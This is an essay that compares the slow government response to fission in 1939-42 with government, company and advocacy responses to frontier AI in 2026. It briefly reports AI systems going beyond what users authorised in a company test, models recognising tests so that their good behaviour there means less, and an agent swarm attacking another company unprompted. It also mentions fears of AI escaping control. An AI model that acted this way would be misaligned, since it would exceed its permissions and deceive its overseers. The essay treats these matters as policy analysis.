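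A score of 82 per cent does not mean that automation is 82 per cent complete, because the missing items may be the hardest ones and a person still has to find and fix them. The economic effects could therefore look small for a long time and then grow quickly, as one task after another no longer needs checking. An official who waits for the effects to appear in employment figures would see them only at the last stage.

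### Claims that also sell a product

OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra "a new standard for professional work" and promises professional outputs that match industry standards. On Epoch AI's tasks, the model never met the standard. OpenAI may well have had other professions in mind, but an official who compared the page with Epoch AI's results would have reason to read the next launch page more sceptically.

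Safety claims appear in the same setting. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and described a test of whether models go beyond what the user authorised when given a difficult or impossible task. An older model, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This result may be accurate and important, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and had a commercial reason to want that result. Frontier models also often identify a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in actual use.

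Officials are sensible to discount such claims up to a point, but they risk discounting warnings as well. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also praising it, so a suspicious official can treat the warning as advertising. Frisch and Peierls had nothing to sell, and an official who suspected their motives could still check their arithmetic. For AI, the nearest substitute is a test by someone with no product to sell, on tasks the company did not choose.

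### What no product can settle

Tests of present models give limited evidence about whether people could lose control of later ones. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe mainly because of what they could not yet do. The Army could test a bomb in an empty desert, but there is no comparable way to show that a very capable system will escape human control, because a full demonstration would mean actually losing control of it.

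Effects on society are hard to infer from a product for a different reason, because they depend on how people use it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that high scores on tests of professional work would mean that people in those jobs delegate more and do less by hand, not that AI could do whole jobs from start to finish. Whether employers then need more staff or fewer depends on demand for the work, which no test of the model measures. The physicists had the same limitation. Churchill and Roosevelt learned from the critical mass that they could have a bomb, but nothing about the arms race that would follow.

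What AI will be able to do in a few years matters most to a government deciding whether to act early. Officials still have to rely on forecasts for this, as they did in 1940, and well-informed forecasters disagree. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind during the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

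Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Ord, in a separate essay that Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient and can benefit from a machine that persistently tries thousands of ideas. He adds that Anthropic reported Claude leading more than 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though this is the company's own figure and warrants the usual caution.

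There is also evidence against Patel's forecast. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but finding new techniques is close to the ability Patel's forecast depends on.

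One of Patel's readers objected that he used AI every day in a real job and saw nothing like what Patel forecasts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel largely accepts the observation. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. But his forecast concerns what happens once AI can do AI research, so a reader's experience with today's products at work, good or bad, neither confirms nor refutes it.

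In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a chance of 10 to 20 per cent that AI would improve itself into something beyond any human expert within about three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 per cent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

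These figures describe different events, which makes them hard to compare, but the disagreement is not unusually large. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities differ by a factor of roughly three to five, whereas the MAUD Committee's mass for a bomb was about 20 times Frisch and Peierls's first figure for the critical mass. The physicists had the advantage of knowing which measurement would resolve their disagreement.

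Erdil says his disagreement with Kokotajlo comes down to whether, with a fixed supply of chips, each improvement in how AI uses them would help produce enough further improvement to keep the process going. This is a little like asking whether *k* is above 1. But physicists in Paris and at Columbia could each count neutrons and, although their counts differed, agree that a fission released more than one. Most of the data on AI's contribution to AI research belongs to a few companies. Even with the data, researchers would have to agree on what counts as an improvement and assume that the rate they measured this year would hold for much better systems.

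Erdil and Kokotajlo did agree that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan. A government that accepted this would not have to wait for the forecasters to agree on a number. In April 1940 Thomson's group started work based on a figure that nobody had checked, because checking it took little effort compared with the harm that being wrong could have done.

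## Why governments were slow, and why they are slow now

Thomson's group in Britain took fifteen months to check whether a bomb was possible. The Uranium Committee in Washington had a six-month head start and the president's backing, but by the summer of 1941 it still could not give Roosevelt an answer.

The American delay had three parts. Roosevelt heard about fission nine months after it became public. Another two years passed before Bush brought him a finding that justified a large effort. Roosevelt gave the go-ahead on 9 October 1941 but didn't approve the full-scale plants until nearly fifteen months later, although the work sped up for most of that time.

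Some officials knew about fission much sooner than Roosevelt. George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia, telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 to arrange Fermi's talk with its officers. The Navy expressed interest and asked for further news, but nothing else came of the meeting, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's August 1945 history. So part of the government knew about it within about two months, but did not check what it had heard.

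### Briggs's committee

The Uranium Committee began quickly, then slowed down. Eleven days after its first meeting, it reported to Roosevelt that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possibilities, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first $6,000 didn't arrive until February 1940. In April the committee learned that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and that a large part of a Berlin research institute was now working on uranium. It decided to wait for a measurement from Columbia. In June a group of advisers asked for about $140,000, and in November Columbia got the first contract, for $40,000.

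Many people blamed Briggs. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained in early 1941 that he was "slow, conservative, methodical" and used to the pace of a peacetime bureau. Ord calls the committee badly run and short of resources. But Briggs also had very little power. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes an informal body that relied on the Army and Navy for money until Bush took it over in June 1940, and neither service was enthusiastic. Bush's organisation could pay for research but had no authority to develop or buy a new weapon, so a year later he had to ask Roosevelt for a stronger one, the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

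Lack of money probably slowed the US government less than it seems. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while MIT's radar laboratory had a budget of several million. But the calculation that changed minds in Britain had cost almost nothing. A richer Uranium Committee would probably have built its pile of uranium and graphite sooner, but it would still not have known how much uranium-235 a bomb needed.

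The committee worked mostly on the wrong question, which was whether natural uranium could sustain a slow-neutron chain reaction in graphite. That question mattered for power, and reactors of this kind later became the way to make plutonium, but the answer could not settle whether a uranium-235 bomb would work. Americans who did consider such a bomb assumed it would use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle.

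In the spring of 1941 Briggs asked for an impartial review, and Bush had the National Academy of Sciences appoint a committee under Arthur Compton. Its first report focused on generating power, which troubled Bush, so he added two engineers to the committee and asked for a second report. The extra engineering advice helped little because nobody had told the reviewers about fast neutrons.

According to the Nuclear Museum's website, the British had already sent Washington the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which contained the answer, but nobody circulated it among the American physicists.

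### The reports in the safe

In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, who was in the United States on radar business, went to ask why the Americans had not responded to the British findings. Oliphant was dismayed to learn that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum) without showing them to his committee. Holden (2018), in a journal article on Oliphant, also writes that British reports stayed locked up and led to no action.

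It is less clear which reports these were. The Nuclear Museum says Oliphant sent the MAUD report around March 1941, four months before the committee finished it. Atomic Archive says Thomson gave Conant the official version on 3 October, after Oliphant's visit. So Briggs probably had drafts and earlier papers in his safe. His scientists would have found the main idea in those too.

The final report's time in the safe can't have caused much delay. Bush and Conant had a draft by July and took its findings to Roosevelt in October, so a better-run committee could have saved at most about three months. Failing to circulate the earlier papers was more serious. If American physicists had read Frisch and Peierls's argument in the autumn of 1940, they might have had a sound assessment up to a year sooner.

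Secrecy contributed to this. Karl Compton thought it was holding Briggs back even further, and a cautious official with a secret foreign document could easily think it his duty to lock it away. Secrecy may also have helped by keeping Compton's review partly independent of the British one. His reviewers never received the British report, so Atomic Archive counts the two sets of findings as independent evaluations. But Ernest Lawrence sat on the review committee, and by Ord's account Oliphant had told him the British results in person.

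### Quick in Britain, with little to spend

Britain was faster partly because Thomson's group started with a specific claim about a bomb, which it could try to prove wrong. The British were not simply better at listening to scientists. Thomson had already given up on uranium once. According to a colleague quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Oliphant thought before the MAUD Committee existed that the authorities would never support a large scheme until someone had seen the heat from a chain reaction. The government approved a large scheme in August 1941 without that demonstration.

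But Britain could not afford to build the bomb by itself in wartime. The MAUD Committee recommended working with the Americans, and Oliphant told them that the job was up to them. The MAUD report was effective in Washington because it was written by scientists whom Gosling describes as distinguished and highly credible with Bush, Conant and the president. The United States had been slower than Britain to assess the bomb, but it used the British assessment and its own money to build one.

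### Commitment by instalments

The American commitment came in several steps. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt let Bush discuss construction needs with the Army and said he could find the money, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush sent him Compton's findings on 27 November. Roosevelt did not reply for almost eight weeks, but this delayed very little. Vice President Wallace convened a meeting on 16 December that approved Bush's new organisation. Two days later Lawrence got $400,000 for his method of separating isotopes, more than the government had approved for the sixteen earlier projects combined. By March 1942 officials were planning a budget of $85 million, $53 million of it from the Army.

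In September 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum, Conant said that nothing significant would happen unless the country got into the job "with everything we've got". The effort did not reach that level until the end of 1942. Roosevelt could increase it in stages because each stage gave Bush enough evidence and organisation to ask for the next. The bomb is therefore no precedent for governments recognising AI in a single dramatic decision.

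### Four years since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later, President Biden signed his executive order on large training runs. In the same week, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models.

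| Date | Step | What officials can do with it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order | Require reports on very large training runs and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Nothing binding | Later summits have followed |
| November 2023 | British and American AI safety institutes | Test models, mostly when companies agree | Both active under new names |
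| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Demand information from companies and fine them | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| 4 October 2026 | US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal agencies and consult outsiders | Two months old |
| 30 November 2026 | British Cabinet committee on AI | Coordinate ministers | Newly announced |
| 2027 | Manchester Compact | Depends on what the G20 agrees | A British proposal |

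By this measure governments recognised AI quickly. The United States had a binding executive order within a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas almost three years passed between the news of fission and Roosevelt's first go-ahead. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Roosevelt, by contrast, was president throughout the period from 1939 to 1942, and each of his decisions on the bomb added to the last.

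The EU took the stages in a different order. The European Commission committed itself to a way of regulating AI before anyone had assessed the kind of AI that later worried governments most. The AI Act it proposed in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

Local officials also noticed AI. Hatz and three colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023. By 2023, most supported government regulation of AI, and Republican support had grown to a majority. Many also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Local officials don't decide national security policy, so the surveys are only indirect evidence about the people who do. But they fit the general pattern that many officials had heard of AI and far fewer felt able to judge it.

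### The Super Intelligence Force and the Manchester Compact

Trump announced his AI task force on 4 October 2026, a few days after AI executives visited the White House and, he said, signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves. He named it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal work to keep America in the lead and consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations, among others. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent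 are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

These people are powerful, but the task force's announced job is to coordinate and consult, which does not by itself let it inspect a model or stop a release. In that respect it is closer to the Uranium Committee of 1939 than to the Army under Groves.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced Britain's Cabinet committee on AI exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, and will chair it himself. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also sets out the Manchester Compact, which Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

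- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

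The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and by then companies will probably have replaced today's models several times. Burnham admitted that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Britain has gone further on cyberattacks. The latest Budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would fine those that don't meet its requirements. Britain is therefore at the commitment stage for AI-assisted hacking, but mostly still at the assessment stage for loss of control.

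### Who can check the claim

Burnham acted on a letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which the institute published the same day under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They told him they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

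Like the MAUD report, the letter gave the government the view of a competent group it trusted. But the MAUD Committee could give Churchill a weight of uranium, a cost and a date for the first bomb. Although two of those estimates were far too low, they gave him something definite to approve. De Zoete and Burnikell could offer only a possibility and a warning that evidence was lacking. Burnham responded within a day of the letter's date, mostly with a committee and a plan for negotiations.

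They had to rely on companies for some of the facts. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the letter, lists figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic's figure is the 26 per cent for AI-led research that Patel also cites. AISI can test models, but it can watch a company's researchers at work only with the company's permission. In 1940 the British government could pay universities to measure uranium without needing permission from anyone who already had the results.

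The American government may have better access to unreleased AI models than the public record suggests. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA) examines these models more thoroughly than outsiders know. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several of them. Axios does not name the models or explain how the government made the companies comply, so the article is weak evidence that a system of regulation exists. If the report is right, the government has been restricting AI in private while publicly opposing its regulation. Outsiders may think officials are slower than they are, as an American newspaper reader would have in October 1941.

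### Informed governments that disagree

Ignorance was not the main reason governments were slow even in 1940, and it explains still less about AI, although the usual lesson from fission is that governments are slow because someone has yet to tell them. Trump revoked Biden's order fifteen months after Bletchley, when AI was in the news every day. He had a different aim. His task force is meant to keep America ahead, whereas Burnham's compact is meant to keep people in control. In February 2025 the American and British governments, which had both signed the declaration at Bletchley, declined to sign the one at an AI summit in Paris. In 1941 American and British officials were unsure whether a bomb would work, but they agreed that Germany must not get one first.

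But general awareness of AI can hide ignorance of what particular models can do. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown as an issue since he became prime minister in July 2026, so he was evidently still surprised after four years of headlines. Earlier that year, officials had also learned from the Mythos warnings about a specific ability that few of them had been following. On this view, officials' awareness is never complete, because each new model may give them something else to learn.

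Officials may also disagree about aims because the danger has been poorly assessed. While nobody can show them how large it is, they can choose the aim they like best, and better evidence might bring them together. The NSA's recent conduct gives this argument some support. After AI companies privately reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, the administration asked them to pause that work. Although it dislikes regulation, it acted within months on a specific claim in a field where its own experts could judge the evidence.

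The difficulty of assessing AI is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the public arguments about aims suggest, at least for dangers as definite as a broken code. Assessment is less likely to settle what to do about AI that replaces workers or automates research, because two governments could agree completely on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether to slow it down.

### What a competent owner needs

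A good report is of little use unless it reaches someone who understands it and has to respond, and that lesson from Briggs's safe does carry over to AI. In 1941 the British findings went to Briggs, who had no duty to answer them, and secrecy kept them from people who would have known what they meant. The same could easily happen with a confidential risk summary, or with a test result that a company lets only a few officials see.

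Expertise alone is not enough. Briggs was a physicist who ran a national laboratory, so he seemed an excellent choice. Bush, an engineer, had money to distribute, authority over the people doing the work, and a willingness to press the president for decisions.

Clayton has access to Trump and oversees the NSA, which Axios considers the only federal agency able to test the best models thoroughly. Axios thinks the agency's role almost certainly influenced his selection. But his background is in financial regulation, as Combs notes in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026), so he will depend on others to tell him which technical reports are important. That can work if they are able to interrupt him.

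Burnham's committee may correct a problem that his government made worse in July 2026, when it broke up Britain's science department and spread responsibility for AI across four departments. Wilson called the change a mistake in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* (2026). As chair, the prime minister can settle arguments between departments, but he has little time to read test results, so somebody else has to follow the evidence from week to week.

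Bush did that job in 1942. Roosevelt finally returned Compton's findings that January and advised Bush to keep them in his own safe. By then Bush had put Compton, Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey in charge of the research.

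## Scientists and company leaders as advocates

Bush could press Roosevelt for decisions in 1941 because other scientists had already pressed Bush. The most famous advocates, Einstein and Szilard, probably did less to bring about the bomb than Mark Oliphant and Ernest Lawrence, whom popular accounts rarely mention. People who hope to alert a government to AI often think of Einstein's letter, so they may be copying the wrong example.

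### From Szilard to Bush

Wellerstein, the historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that the importance of Einstein's letter is debatable, although the popular story is that it started the Manhattan Project. Sachs already knew about fission and was steering Roosevelt towards it, so the letter mostly gave him an occasion to raise it. The result was a committee with a modest brief. Wellerstein thinks that without the letter a similar committee would have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission. He admits that this is speculation, and that the committee that did form may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

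By 1941 the American view was that a reactor would probably work but a bomb would be too difficult to justify the effort. Ord attributes the change in this view to Oliphant's visit that August. Oliphant gave Lawrence the British results, and both men then argued in Washington for going ahead with a bomb. Oliphant's part is easy to exaggerate, since Bush and Conant had a draft of the MAUD report before he arrived. But he could answer questions about the findings, and Lawrence, who had a Nobel Prize and a large laboratory, was hard for American officials to ignore.

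| Person | What he did | Stage he moved |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Campaigned for secrecy; helped Einstein write to Roosevelt | American awareness |
| Einstein | Lent the letter his name | American awareness |
| Oliphant | Passed on Frisch and Peierls's memorandum; argued the British case in America | British assessment, then American assessment |
| Lawrence | Took up the British case in Washington; sat on Compton's review | American assessment and commitment |
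| Bush | Took the findings to Roosevelt; reorganised the research; asked for full-scale production | American commitment |

Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably the most important person in getting the project started, because only he had both the power and the will to turn a small investigation into a production programme. In late 1942 Bush expected the bomb to cost $400 million and production to begin around the turn of 1945. It cost five times as much, but his date was nearly right, partly by luck.

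After the government committed itself, the scientists who had made the case lost most of their influence. In 1942 Bush limited questions of general policy to five people, and Szilard, Oliphant and Lawrence were not among them.

### Szilard's record

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published Grace's report on whether Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* lists the main conclusions. Szilard's predictions were very good. He foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any then in use, and the part such a weapon might play in the war with Germany.

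Szilard's actions were less successful. In 1934 he took out a secret patent on the chain reaction. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. Wellerstein thinks he wanted the military's attention, and that British officials had reason to treat him as something of a crank. The patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and Szilard planned to start looking for it in elements far from uranium.

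Szilard's campaign for secrecy kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged other scientists to censor themselves, until Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. MIRI reports that the campaign probably slowed the German project a little on average, but that this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The Einstein–Szilard letter did alert Roosevelt, but the resulting committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

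Szilard's success was therefore limited at best, and judging it depends on which of his aims one counts. In 1939 he wanted America to take the bomb seriously before Germany built one, but by 1945 he was petitioning against the use of the American bomb. Anyone who warns a government about a dangerous technology may speed up its development, and Szilard could not withdraw his warning.

### Whether an advocate must be the decision-maker

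Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a harsher lesson in their case study *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. Their thesis, quoted in Langosco's review *Linkpost* (2022), is that to influence decisions reliably you "must yourself be the decision-maker". They argue that prestige, expertise, sound reasoning and access to leaders are not enough.

In 1944 Bohr urged the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets, but the next month he and Churchill secretly agreed to keep the project hidden, continue developing the weapon after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. In 1945 Szilard could not persuade Oppenheimer to oppose bombing Japanese cities, and his petition probably never reached President Truman.

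Langosco accepts a milder version of the thesis, that leading researchers' opinions do not by themselves determine how a government uses what they build. Researchers who want influence therefore need to understand the institution and have a concrete idea of how to change its decision. Ramiro, a commenter on the review, adds that Bohr and Szilard may have failed because their task was so hard. Officials saw them as experts on building the bomb but not on how to use it. Chance also played a part, since Szilard had just been encouraged about a memorandum to Roosevelt when he heard that Roosevelt was dead. Ramiro contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, where scientists with no more influence than Bohr got much of what they wanted because it was closer to what governments wanted.

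The events of 1941 also favour the milder version. Oliphant did not make decisions for either government, but within about two months of his visit Roosevelt had told Bush to go ahead. Oliphant was offering a weapon to a government that expected to be at war, whereas Bohr was asking two governments to give up an advantage. Burja and Lerangis's thesis fits requests for restraint much better than offers of power.

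The leaders of AI companies are now mostly asking for restraint, so Bohr's failure in 1944 is a closer precedent for them than Einstein's letter. Unlike Bohr, each of them can delay their own company's models without persuading anyone in government, but they cannot delay a rival's.

### Why officials believed the physicists

Churchill and Roosevelt heard about the bomb from only a few people, who by late 1941 largely agreed on the physics. The agreement had come late, since Fermi and Thomson had both been doubters. But the leaders heard little of the argument, and each learned its conclusion from an adviser he already trusted.

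Unlike fission in 1939 to 1942, AI has hundreds of researchers and executives who give their views in public. Their forecasts differ widely, so an official can find a distinguished expert to support almost any policy. Even the companies that call for regulation don't agree on what it should contain. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules, as well as opposition from some competitors, campaigners and governments.

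The physicists also had no product to sell. Szilard held a patent on the chain reaction, but Wellerstein explains that physicists of his generation used patents partly to put commercial profits back into science. By contrast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI run companies that investors value at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

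Because Germany might build a bomb, the physicists could simply advise Britain and America to build one sooner. The leaders of AI companies are warning about their own products, and fear of an enemy complicates their advice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to slow down because they could lose control of their models, but he opposes a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

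None of the physicists' advantages carries over well to AI, so officials have good reason to be harder to convince than Roosevelt was about the bomb, even if the danger is just as real.

### From open letters to draft laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific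 agreement that it could be done safely.

The three company leaders signed only the statement that did not ask them to stop anything. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

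The one-sentence statement gave officials nothing to check and nothing to approve or refuse. Even Einstein's letter had asked for something definite, a go-between who would keep the government informed and look for money. The companies' requests became more definite during 2026:

- In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards, as reported in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).
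- By mid-July each had published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but not on Washington's role in it.
- On 12 September Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers.
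- On 30 November all three companies spoke out again within hours of one another, in separate statements.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

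Amodei's November essay outlines possible legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main elements: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

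OpenAI's request was less complete. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global agreement on human control.

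By then eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The Uranium Committee first met just over eleven weeks after the date on Einstein's letter, and it too had little power at first. By that standard the companies had not waited long, but eleven weeks is a long time if AI is improving as fast as they say.

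### Voters, judges and lobbyists

Szilard's only realistic hope was the executive branch. AI advocates who fail to persuade a president can turn to Congress, the states, the courts or the public, and so can their opponents.

On 12 November four non-profit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on a California law against unfair competition. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems,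 and that the groups have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them. Swenson notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI going really badly at one in four, and that Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". A judge only has to decide whether the companies are breaking California law now, not whether either man is right about the future. The case is therefore narrower than its publicity suggests, but if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, it could reveal evidence that no official has seen.

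Voters have mostly encountered AI through data centres. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, chiefly because of the environment and their quality of life. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the midterm elections on 3 November. This puts real pressure on politicians, but they could satisfy much of it by having data centres built elsewhere, without learning what a frontier model can do.

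AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before those elections. Much of it went to two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, although Anthropic did not allow its millions to be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Amodei personally gave $1 million.

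The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him and Public First spent more supporting him. He lost to another Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that they knew how unpopular AI had become. Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

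Spending on lobbyists is smaller but growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration, since the Bores race drew money on both sides, but each side's money came largely from people with a stake in AI companies.

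### Promotion or testimony

An official can read the companies' warnings as self-interested promotion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

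The warnings can also be read as testimony from the people who know the models best and would lose money if officials believed them. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The company recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, over a third of the latest doubling time on METR's measure. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". Many employees of both companies reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

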